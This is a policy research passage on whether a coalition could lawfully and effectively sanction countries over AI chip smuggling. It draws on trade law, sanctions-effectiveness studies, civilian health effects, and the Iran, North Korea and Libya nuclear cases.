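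A coalition could do the same for AI chips fairly quickly, with shared lists of chips, suspected smugglers and forbidden customers. National authorities could then prosecute traders and seize goods, which none of the other legal routes allows directly. But the lists create no obligation between the governments. Any of them can drop a company from its list or issue a licence that the others would refuse, as the United States did when it opened the way for H200 sales to China. The EU can also adopt sanctions only if all its member states agree, so a single government can hold them up.

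**Reaching companies abroad.** International law requires a state to have a recognised connection to the conduct it regulates. The most widely accepted connections are that the conduct takes place on the state's territory or involves its nationals. Secondary sanctions often lack both. The American Helms-Burton Act of 1996, for example, penalises anyone who does business involving property that Cuba confiscated from Americans, whatever their nationality and wherever they are. Franchini reports that lawyers widely consider such sanctions illegal. They can't be justified as countermeasures either, because they fall on third countries that have done nothing wrong.

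China has raised a similar objection to American control over foreign-made chips, complaining at the WTO that the United States "compels" other countries to follow its rules.

A coalition could weaken this objection by regulating only conduct within its members' own territory. For example, the United States could forbid banks in New York to hold accounts for a foreign bank, rather than fine the foreign bank for a loan between two companies in Asia. But the two measures might put much the same pressure on the foreign bank, so its government may not care about the distinction.

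Some governments have responded with blocking statutes, which forbid their companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU adopted one in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and China now has blocking laws too. A European company can then be penalised in the United States for continuing a deal and in Europe for dropping it. A coalition that relied on secondary sanctions could easily put its own members' companies in this position.

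Franchini argues for an exception when secondary sanctions enforce a Security Council resolution. Some of the 1996 American sanctions on Libya matched UN bans on supplying arms and aircraft parts. A state that let its companies supply those goods was already violating its UN obligations, so it could hardly complain as an innocent third party. The argument did not extend to Iran, because the Council had not ordered such measures against Iran at the time.

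The same reasoning might apply to a treaty that required its parties to stop chip smuggling. If a party let smugglers operate, it would violate the treaty, and sanctions on companies there would be easier to defend. The argument is untested and would not cover countries outside the treaty.

American lawmakers seem undeterred by such objections. A US law signed in September 2026 lets the president impose tariffs of up to 100% on goods from certain countries that buy Russian oil or gas, or help Russia evade sanctions, according to TPM Consultants' *October 2026* (2026).

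### Would trade law allow it?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, generally forbids members to ban exports or to treat one member worse than another. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) finds that American chip controls appear to conflict with both rules, though it is less clear how a WTO panel would decide. The controls' legality may therefore depend on the GATT's security exception, Article XXI.

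Article XXI allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The article also exempts measures that members take to fulfil their UN Charter obligations on peace and security.

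For decades, the United States argued that each country could judge for itself whether the security exception applied. A WTO panel first ruled on this in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on the ruling, quotes the panel's conclusion that the exception is "not totally 'self-judging'". Governments have wide discretion to decide what their security requires, but they must act in good faith, and a panel can check whether an emergency existed. The panel ruled for Russia because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly such an emergency.

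Later panels have been less accommodating:

| Case | Measure | Did the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Refusal to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television | No. There was an emergency, but the refusal had no plausible connection to security |
| United States, 2022 | Tariffs on imported steel and aluminium | No. There was no emergency |
| United States, 2022 | Requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese | No. Relations had not come close enough to breaking down |

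China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022, but the case has never reached a panel. Jaffe thinks the United States would struggle to prove an emergency and would do better to argue that the controls keep chips from the Chinese military. Reports that the Chinese military has bought restricted Nvidia chips would help this argument.

Sanctions would be harder to justify if the coalition's concern was the danger of AI itself. If it withheld chips because a civilian laboratory might lose control of a powerful model, for example, it could not easily claim to be restricting military supplies. It would have to persuade a panel that the danger amounted to an emergency in international relations, or get a Security Council resolution. The rules on trade in services, which would probably cover rented computing power, contain a similar exception, so the same difficulty would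 arise there.

In practice, the WTO could do little to stop the coalition. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body for six years, and did so for the 100th time in September 2026, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A country that loses a case can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that doesn't function. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its tax credits, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). It has also proposed that when a country invokes the security exception, panels should note the claim without reviewing it (*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026)).

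If the United States can cite security without review, China can do the same when it restricts exports in return.

### Which route reaches whom?

| Target | Security Council | Treaty clause | Countermeasures | National measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private smuggler | Yes. All states would have to act | Indirectly, if parties must pass laws against smuggling | No. They apply only between states | Yes, if the person, goods or money are within reach |
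| Negligent host state | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it | Yes, if it has joined and the treaty requires it to stop smuggling | Only if it had a legal duty to act | Yes, by refusing sales, but penalties on its companies are open to challenge |
| Party that cheats | Yes, but the United States and China can protect themselves | Yes, if the party can't block the decision | Yes, at least by injured states | Yes |
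| Non-party | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it | No, though parties can agree not to supply it | Hardly ever, because it has broken no obligation | Yes, within the limits of trade law |

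## How often do sanctions work, and does acting together help?

A coalition's sanctions can have a sound legal basis and still fail to achieve their aims. Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about one in twenty cases to about one in three, mostly because researchers disagree about what counts as success.

### A third of cases, or one in twenty?

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) provides the best-known count of how often sanctions succeed. It covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador in 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so the book records 204 observations and classes 70 of them (34%) as successes.

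Hufbauer and colleagues gave each observation two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its goal and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the marks and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A sender that got everything it wanted (4) with only minor help from sanctions (2) therefore scores 8, a failure, while a partial result (3) with a modest contribution (3) scores 9, a success. The success rate would be 54% if only the first mark counted.

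| Sender's goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |

Sanctions over AI chips could fall into several of these rows, because their aims could range from a modest goal, such as persuading a friendly government to inspect a few warehouses, to a major policy change, such as persuading a great power to abandon its largest training runs.

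Sanctions also seem to work better when the target has had good relations with the sender. They succeeded in 46% of observations where relations had been cordial and 19% where they had been hostile, and most of the successes against hostile targets also involved military force or the threat of it. This suggests that a US-led coalition would be more likely to succeed against Malaysia than against China. The data also contain few targets like China, since in the median case the sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's.

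Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes claimed in the study's second edition, which had 115 cases and the same 34% success rate. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demand, sanctions were threatened or imposed before it gave in, and no other explanation was more credible. Only five of the 40 met all three conditions.

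| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| It was a trade dispute, not a sanction | 6 |
| The evidence doesn't settle the matter | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. In 1925, for example, the League of Nations rejected economic sanctions against Greece in favour of a naval threat, and Greece backed down. Three of the five remaining successes concerned issues that Pape calls trivial, such as where Canada put its embassy in Israel.

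Pape's method has its own bias. He re-examined the claimed successes but not the claimed failures, so his review could hardly raise the success rate. He also generally credited force when the target conceded long after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, even though years of sanctions might have made the target more willing to give in.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied that it had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it by themselves. A summary of her reply accompanies Pape's response to her, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin considers a similar explanation for the wider dispute, that the two sides are talking about different things. On this reading, the 34% is a rough guide to how often sanctions help alongside other pressure, and Pape's 5% to how often they are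 enough alone.

Neither figure is much evidence of whether a chip embargo can hold a rival back. Pape excludes "strategic embargoes", which deny an adversary particular goods to slow its military progress, because they aren't meant to change its mind. Much of today's chip policy towards China fits that description.

### How two coders can disagree about Taiwan

In August 1976 the United States announced that it would hold up nuclear fuel and reactor licences for Taiwan until Taiwan stopped reprocessing spent fuel, which can yield plutonium for weapons. Early in 1977 Taiwan dismantled the one reprocessing facility it had acknowledged. Hufbauer and colleagues count this as a success.

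Pape counts it as a failure, because Taiwan went on reprocessing at a larger secret plant. By 1988, he writes, Taiwan had enough plutonium for at least ten nuclear weapons. A spy then told the United States, and Taiwan closed the plant and handed over the plutonium. Pape found no evidence of an economic threat that year. He suggests that Taiwan feared a Chinese invasion or the loss of American protection.

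The coders agree that Taiwan closed a plant in 1977, but Pape also asks whether it gave up the activity. His test seems better, since the United States wanted to prevent a bomb, not just to close the plant.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. A government under sanctions might close the data centre inspectors know about and move the chips to a secret one. The coalition would count the sanctions as a success until somebody found the other site, which could take years.

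### Newer datasets

*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) introduces the fourth release of the database of the same name, which covers 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. According to the database's website, 223 of these cases are new, and the data record each case's type, aims and degree of success. The total is almost nine times the number in Hufbauer and colleagues' study, over a shorter period, so the two projects must define a case differently. Their success rates therefore aren't directly comparable, and cases like Taiwan's still require judgement, even in a larger sample.

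The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset includes threats that the sender never carried out. It also records how each dispute ended, such as with the target giving in completely or partly, the sender backing down, or a negotiated settlement. Researchers can decide which endings to count as successes.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars, studied only UN sanctions but judged their effectiveness separately for each purpose. According to *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, the Consortium divided the sanctions into 56 episodes and recorded more than 280 variables for each. It found that UN sanctions were effective 27% of the time when meant to constrain the target or send a signal, but only 10% of the time when meant to coerce.

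This is the most relevant of these results for AI chips, because it covers the aim that Pape leaves out. But there are so few episodes that judging a handful of them differently would change the rates noticeably. The Consortium also defines constraint fairly broadly, to include raising the target's costs and forcing it to change its strategy. A laboratory that had to pay smugglers double for its chips might count as constrained even if it still trained its model.

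The setting was also very different, as 59% of the episodes were mainly about armed conflict, according to Sue Eckert's 2016 testimony to the US Senate. Because so few companies make advanced chips, they are probably easier to cut off than rifles, but chip buyers are much richer than most militias.

### Why coalitions seemed to do worse

The second edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study found that sanctions were less successful on average when international cooperation was greater, and several other early statistical studies agreed. This was surprising, because a target should have fewer ways around sanctions when more countries join in. In the third edition the difference disappeared, with successes and failures both averaging 2.1 on a four-point scale of cooperation.

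One likely reason is that governments seek allies for the hardest cases. Suppose that acting together raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% in easy disputes and from 20% to 30% in hard ones. If governments act alone in 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, they succeed 44 times out of 100. If they form coalitions for 20 easy disputes and 80 hard ones, they succeed only 36 times. Coalitions then have a lower overall success rate, even though they improve the chance of success in both kinds of dispute.

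The third edition offers some support for this explanation. For modest goals, failed sanctions had more cooperation than successful ones (1.9 against 1.5). Successful sanctions had more cooperation when the goal was a major policy change, excluding regime change (2.5 against 1.8), or weakening a military (2.9 against 2.4).

Acting as a coalition can also weaken the sanctions themselves. Members may agree only on the demands and penalties that the most reluctant of them will accept, and the target can prepare while they negotiate. If one government wants to cut off all AI chips and another will block only the fastest, the joint sanction may well cover only the fastest.

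A coalition is easier to split when it makes several demands rather than one. If one member cares mostly about smuggling, another about undeclared data centres and a third about large training runs, the target can offer to stop the smuggling and hope that the first member loses interest in the other demands.

Members may also cheat after agreeing to sanctions. Each government has companies that would profit from selling to the target, and each can hope that the others will keep up the pressure. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that this is the main weakness of ad hoc coalitions, and that an international organisation can counter it. The organisation can watch for cheating and reassure each member that the others are still taking part. Its authority also helps governments resist domestic companies that want an exemption.

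### The later evidence

Bapat and Morgan (2009) tested three explanations for the apparent failure of coalitions, but found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones in the TIES data. The results also supported the argument that the benefit of acting together depends on how many issues are at stake and whether an international institution is involved.

In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2013), Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues tested which findings held up when they changed the statistical model. Two factors were consistently associated with success: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target. Many other supposed causes were linked to success in some models but not in others.

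The older data give much weaker support for institutions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that an international organisation backed the sanctions in 21% of successes and 22% of failures. The difference was more favourable for sanctions meant to weaken a military (22% of successes, 10% of failures), but that 22% is only two of nine cases. Hufbauer and colleagues also counted an organisation only if the target belonged to it, so their definition would cover an AI treaty body's sanctions on its own members but not on a country that never joined.

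The newer evidence seems stronger, because the TIES data also include disputes that ended at the threat stage. It gives reason to doubt that a loose arrangement such as the San Francisco Declaration, which has working groups but no agreed penalties, would do as well as a body with staff and rules. But it doesn't show that creating an institution makes sanctions succeed, since governments may be more willing to work through one when they already agree.

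### Getting others to join, and to stay out of the way

Lisa Martin, another political scientist, studied how coalitions form. She argues that the leading sender has to convince the others that it is committed, and that it does this best by accepting costs itself. A government that bans its own companies' sales before asking others to do the same is more believable than one that asks its allies to go first.

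By this standard, the United States has sent mixed signals on AI chips. It gave up large sales to China for years, but in 2026 it approved exports of hundreds of thousands of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. At the same time, Congress was considering a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan sell China less chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government could reasonably object to ASML having to give up revenue when Nvidia doesn't.

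Hufbauer and colleagues doubt that high costs at home help. They warn that protests from companies that lose business can obscure the leading country's signal of commitment. This is compatible with Martin's argument, which explains why allies join, because protests at home affect how long the leading country can keep the sanctions going.

Countries outside the coalition can offset much of the effect of its sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues call a power that openly helps the target a "black knight". Targets had such help in 11% of the successes and 23% of the failures. Sanctions succeeded about 21% of the time when the target had help and 38% when it didn't. Cases with a black knight also lasted more than 13 years on average, and the rest under six. Some of that difference may be reverse causation, because a long dispute gives the target more time to find a backer.

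These figures leave out ordinary evasion and covert trade, which Hufbauer and colleagues regard as part of every sanctions episode. Bryan Early's research on sanctions evasion shows how much this trade matters. Many countries that undermine sanctions have no dispute with the sender and only want the profit. Sanctions push up prices in the target country, so whoever keeps selling there earns more. Early found that the sender's allies are often among these sellers, perhaps because they expect the sender to forgive them.

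Unlike with oil or grain, few countries outside a coalition of the main producers could supply their own advanced AI chips, so most third countries could only resell chips made by coalition members. The coalition could respond to resale by selling those countries fewer chips. This wouldn't work against Huawei or any other chipmaker with its own supply chain.

### Successful threats leave nothing to count

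Another problem is that most of the older statistics concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed, rather than only threatened. A target that expects to give in eventually would do better to give in at the threat and avoid the damage, so those that hold out until the sanctions begin are more stubborn than average or don't believe the threat.

Suppose a coalition threatens 100 governments with sanctions and 40 comply at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of those then comply. A dataset that covers only imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 20%, but the success rate for threats and sanctions together is 52%.

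Only 11 of the 204 observations in Hufbauer and colleagues' data are cases where the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The TIES data were designed to fill this gap, and the 2013 study by Bapat and colleagues found clear differences between what makes sanctions succeed when threatened and once imposed.

Selection can also hide failures, because a sender may quietly drop the matter when a target ignores its threat. Counting threats as well as sanctions could therefore raise or lower the overall success rate, depending on how often senders bluff.

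Countries sometimes comply without an explicit threat. Pape suggests studying whether landlocked countries adjust their policies in advance to suit the neighbours they depend on for trade. Countries that need American chips may do the same. If Malaysia inspects its data centres more carefully because the Bureau of Industry and Security has said it might punish countries that tolerate evasion, that change won't appear in any list of imposed sanctions.

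### Harm to civilians

Broad sanctions can kill many people. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) estimate in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health) that unilateral sanctions are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000), about as many as armed conflict kills worldwide. They compared death rates across countries and over time, and used several statistical methods to separate the effects of sanctions from the effects of the crises that often lead to them.

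The study estimates that sanctions raised death rates most among young children, by about 9% for those under five, compared with about 2% for people aged 60 to 80. The effects were strongest for unilateral, economic and American sanctions. The study found no statistical evidence that UN sanctions raised mortality.

However, a review, *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, reports that UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average. In *Beyond national resilience*, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) also cite an earlier study that found substantial harm from both UN and US sanctions. Sanctions may therefore harm civilians even when many countries have agreed to them.

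These estimates are weak evidence about the effects of a ban on AI chips alone. Sanctions mostly harm health by reducing incomes, public budgets and access to medicine and food. A country without the newest AI chips can still import medicine and food. It might get some medical advances later than other countries, but that is a much smaller and slower harm.

Even narrow sanctions can do harm. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems*, a review of research on poorer countries, describes a study of US sanctions against guerrilla-controlled mines in Congo. The sanctions appear to have raised infant mortality because families near the mines lost income. A chip ban is different because hardly anyone in the target country makes a living selling the banned chips, though people who build or work in data centres there could lose their jobs.

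The risk would grow if a coalition escalated. Cutting off a country's banks could make it harder to pay for medicine even if medicine itself were exempt. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict sales of many ordinary processors to non-parties, whose hospitals and factories need them. The mortality estimates would be much more relevant to measures like these.

A chip ban does limited damage to the target's economy, which makes it relatively humane but also a weak means of coercion. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, about twice as much as failed ones. For an economy of $20 trillion, roughly the size of China's, that would be $660 billion a year. By May 2026, the United States had approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, worth about $30 billion at the H100's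 release price. Losing those chips could cost China more than $30 billion in lost AI services, but the loss would have to be 22 times the chips' value to reach $660 billion.

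## What did sanctions achieve against nuclear programmes?

Sanctions against nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for sanctions over AI hardware, because they targeted governments willing to spend heavily on a single technology. They helped bring about an agreement that shrank Iran's programme for a few years, but they did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its programme partly because of sanctions.

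### Iran: more sanctions and more centrifuges

A nuclear bomb can be made from uranium with a high share of the rare isotope uranium-235. Iran raises that share, or "enriches" the uranium, in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The same centrifuges can produce fuel for most power reactors, which need less than 5% uranium-235, or material for a weapon, which needs about 90%.

Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* lists six resolutions between 2006 and 2010. Their central demand was that Iran stop enriching, and four of them imposed sanctions:

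| Date | Main new measures | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Ban on supplying listed nuclear and missile goods, first asset freezes | Unanimous |
| March 2007 | Ban on buying Iranian arms, 28 more people and organisations added to the asset freeze | Unanimous |
| March 2008 | Travel ban on listed people, wider ban on goods | 14 for, 1 abstention |
| June 2010 | Embargo on major weapons, ban on ballistic missile work, cargo inspections | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention |

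Iran kept adding centrifuges. It announced 3,000 working machines in November 2007 and 4,000 the following August, though it had planned to have 6,000 by then (Los Angeles Times, *Number of centrifuges increases*, 2008). *IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire, 2009) counted 7,052 machines that were enriching or ready to start. By January 2010 the total had fallen to 6,724, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that tracks the programme.

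The ban on nuclear goods may explain part of this delay. But Iran's first centrifuges often broke down, and the Stuxnet worm destroyed some of them around this time, so it is hard to say how much the sanctions contributed.

Iran more than doubled its number of centrifuges in less than two years, even though some commentators thought in 2011 that sanctions had capped its capacity by cutting off the materials for new ones (Jones, 2013, *Iran's Rapid Expansion of its Enrichment Facilities Continues*).

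| Date | Centrifuges installed |
|---|---|
| Late summer 2011 | About 8,000 at Natanz, the main site |
| May 2013 | 16,954 at Natanz and Fordow |
| November 2013 | More than 18,000 |
| After January 2016, under the nuclear agreement | 5,060, with the rest in storage |

Much of this growth took place under the harshest sanctions. In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, the SWIFT payments network disconnected Iranian banks, and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. But a government whose income falls can still protect a favoured programme, and centrifuges cost little compared with the oil revenue Iran still had.

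### The 2015 agreement and the American exit

In July 2015, Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to admit inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that Iran put all but 5,060 of its centrifuges into storage, a cut of more than 70%.

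The sanctions probably helped bring about the agreement, since relief from them was Iran's main reward. But the other governments had also dropped their demand that Iran stop enriching altogether, and in 2013 Iranians had elected a president who promised to negotiate. Iran might have accepted similar terms earlier if anyone had offered them. The agreement could count as a success under the scoring method of Hufbauer and colleagues, because sanctions helped the governments imposing them get part of what they wanted, but it would have more difficulty passing Pape's test.

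The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso report in *Iran’s Vastly Increased Advanced Centrifuge Deployment at Natanz Underground Facility* that Iran had installed 4,000 advanced centrifuges by October 2022. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* gives one advanced model, the IR-2m, five to six times the capacity of the original IR-1. If all 4,000 matched that model, they could do the work of at least 20,000 IR-1s, more than Iran had before the agreement. The number of centrifuges is therefore a poor measure of the programme, much as a count of AI chips is misleading unless it is converted into H100e.

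The American exit also made future promises of relief less believable. A contributor to a book roundtable by ISSF, an academic forum on international security, remarks that the exit showed how tempted presidents are to abandon commitments made by the other political party. Even a president who wants to lift sanctions may struggle to do so. In June 2026 the United States announced a 60-day reprieve under an interim deal, but Shalal and Gardner thought unwinding four decades of restrictions could take years (*Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick*, 2026).

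### How snapback turned the veto round

The negotiators in 2015 knew that if Iran cheated, Russia or China might veto new UN sanctions. They solved this problem by changing the question on which the Security Council would vote. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, set out the procedure:

1. A state in the agreement notifies the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran.
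2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically when the 30 days are over.

The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto to impose sanctions. Snapback instead required such a vote to continue sanctions relief, so France could have brought the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, even if the other 14 members had wanted the relief to continue.

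John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, objected that other countries could use the snapback precedent to get round an American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that all five permanent members had to accept the arrangement in 2015 and would have to accept any future one. This answers Bolton, but the need for their consent also limits the use of snapback for AI, because the United States and China would find it much harder to give up their veto over sanctions on themselves than they did over sanctions on Iran.

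Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, before it was due to expire on 18 October. On 9 September, Iran signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about resuming inspections, so the threat may have led to a concession. The Europeans considered the agreement insufficient because they also wanted Iran to account for its highly enriched uranium and reopen talks with the United States.

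The resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour and nine against, Iran Daily reported. It needed nine votes in favour to pass, so the reversed veto made no difference. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

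### What happened when Russia and China refused to accept it

Russia's ambassador told the Council that there had been no snapback and would be none. Russia and China argue that the United States gave up the right to use the mechanism when it left the agreement, and Russia says that the Europeans lost it by violating their own commitments. France denies any violation. The dispute, which is partly legal, has in practice stopped the UN from supervising the sanctions.

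A committee of all 15 Council members is supposed to oversee the sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China have blocked its work, and it has no chair. In March 2026 the Council voted 11 to two, with two abstentions, to discuss the matter, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, so a majority could hold the meeting but couldn't get the committee working.

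Snapback also revived a panel of experts to investigate violations. Council members have to agree unanimously on who sits on it, and The National reports that Russia and China rejected eight candidates in April. The panel therefore had no members when they vetoed its mandate in September 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). A permanent mandate would not have solved this problem, because a monitoring body also needs a way to appoint its staff that no single member state can block.

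China matters even more as a customer. It bought more than 80% of the oil Iran shipped in 2025, about 1.4 million barrels a day. Reuters' *How a billion-dollar sanctions dodge kept Chinese goods flowing to Iran* describes an arrangement that has let Iran spend the proceeds without using international banks since at least 2021. According to its unnamed sources, a buyer acting for a Chinese state oil trader pays into an obscure Chinese financial entity. About 70% of the money goes to infrastructure projects in Iran, and the rest pays Chinese companies for goods. The sources estimate that $2 billion to $2.5 billion went to goods in the past year.

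Reuters could not verify individual transactions, and most of this trade avoids American sanctions rather than UN ones, which did not ban Iranian oil. But the arrangement shows how a large economy can support a sanctioned state without exposing its own main banks to punishment. CBS News' *If the U.S. wants to end the war with Iran* reported in August 2026 that analysts expected Iran to survive the latest American sanctions unless China faced meaningful ones too.

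Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a longer war in February 2026. Sanctions had not stopped Iranian crude from reaching China through the Strait of Hormuz, but an American naval blockade, reinstated in July, did so at least until early September.

Nobody outside Iran can now say how much of the programme is left. Before the 2025 strikes, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). France has said this is enough for several weapons. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). On 19 November, the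 United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

The strikes make it hard to judge what snapback achieved. Iran argues that it doesn't have to submit to full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it accuses its enemies of using inspections as cover for military action. Iran might have shut out the inspectors even if the sanctions had not returned.

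### North Korea: ten resolutions and an arsenal

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions within days and had passed ten resolutions by the end of 2017. During those years, North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests and developed missiles with enough range to reach the United States. It has continued to test missiles since.

The early sanctions on North Korea mainly covered weapons, nuclear goods and luxuries. In 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council also banned the country's most important exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limited its fuel imports. It told all countries to send North Korean workers home by December 2019. These were among the broadest sanctions the UN has imposed, and Russia and China voted for them.

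North Korea found other sources of money. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 2025) estimates that its hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single attack on the exchange Bybit. The US State Department later put the 2025 total above $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026), and the security firm CrowdStrike put it at $2.02 billion (Fortune, 2026).

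North Korea needs help abroad to turn stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money. The monitoring team found that the country had laundered funds through at least 15 Chinese banks and relied heavily on Chinese traders who exchange cryptocurrency for cash.

North Korean workers abroad bring in more money. In *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the monitoring team estimates that these workers earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, six years after they were all supposed to have gone home. The government takes 80 to 90% of their wages. Estimates of their number range from 35,600 to 101,280, so they are about as hard to count as smuggled chips. They work in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia. Russia disguises some of them as students, and others build military drones there.

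These sums would buy many AI chips. At the H100's release price, $2 billion would buy about 59,000, or about 29,000 if smugglers charged double. Either number is far more than a developer would need to exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A coalition therefore can't assume that a poor, isolated government lacks the money for a dangerous AI project, and would have to make the chips themselves hard to get.

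### Monitoring without the UN

A UN Panel of Experts documented violations of the North Korean sanctions until April 2024. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, while North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine. The United States, South Korea and nine other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* describes the team as filling the gap left by the panel and calls for the UN Security Council to restore the panel.

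The new team's clear advantage is that Russia and China can't veto it. It can also draw on its members' intelligence. Before publishing its report on workers, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, and it promises to publicise the efforts of governments that investigate or send workers home. In 2024 it gave China most of the information about Chinese banks and traders, well before publishing it. But the team has no UN mandate, and its members are the United States and close partners, so the governments it accuses can dismiss it as partisan.

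The team helps enforce sanctions that still legally bind every UN member. A monitoring team for AI chips could copy its methods, but it would have no equivalent obligations to rely on unless states first agreed to some.

In October 2026 the team's members and the EU issued a statement backing continued enforcement. North Korea called it a "strategic failure" and said sanctions would not affect its status as a nuclear power (Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)). North Korea's conduct over 20 years supports this claim, although governments under sanctions would say the same whether or not it was true. The sanctions may well have slowed the programme by making parts and money harder to obtain, but they did not end it.

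### Libya and the Khan network

Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, before it could enrich uranium on any significant scale. It had bought most of the technology from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's programme, then sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private firms. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on one of his models.

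Libya had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made many of the parts and traders in Dubai forwarded them, much as AI servers travel through third countries today. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials removed containers of centrifuge parts.

The order of events helps to separate the effects of this seizure from those of the sanctions:

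| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | The United States bans nearly all trade with Libya |
| 1992–1993 | The UN imposes sanctions because Libya won't hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing |
| April 1999 | Libya hands them over, and the UN suspends its sanctions |
| March 2003 | Libya approaches Britain about giving up its weapons programmes |
| October 2003 | The *BBC China* is diverted |
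| December 2003 | Libya renounces its nuclear and chemical weapons |
| 2004 | The United States lifts most of its sanctions |

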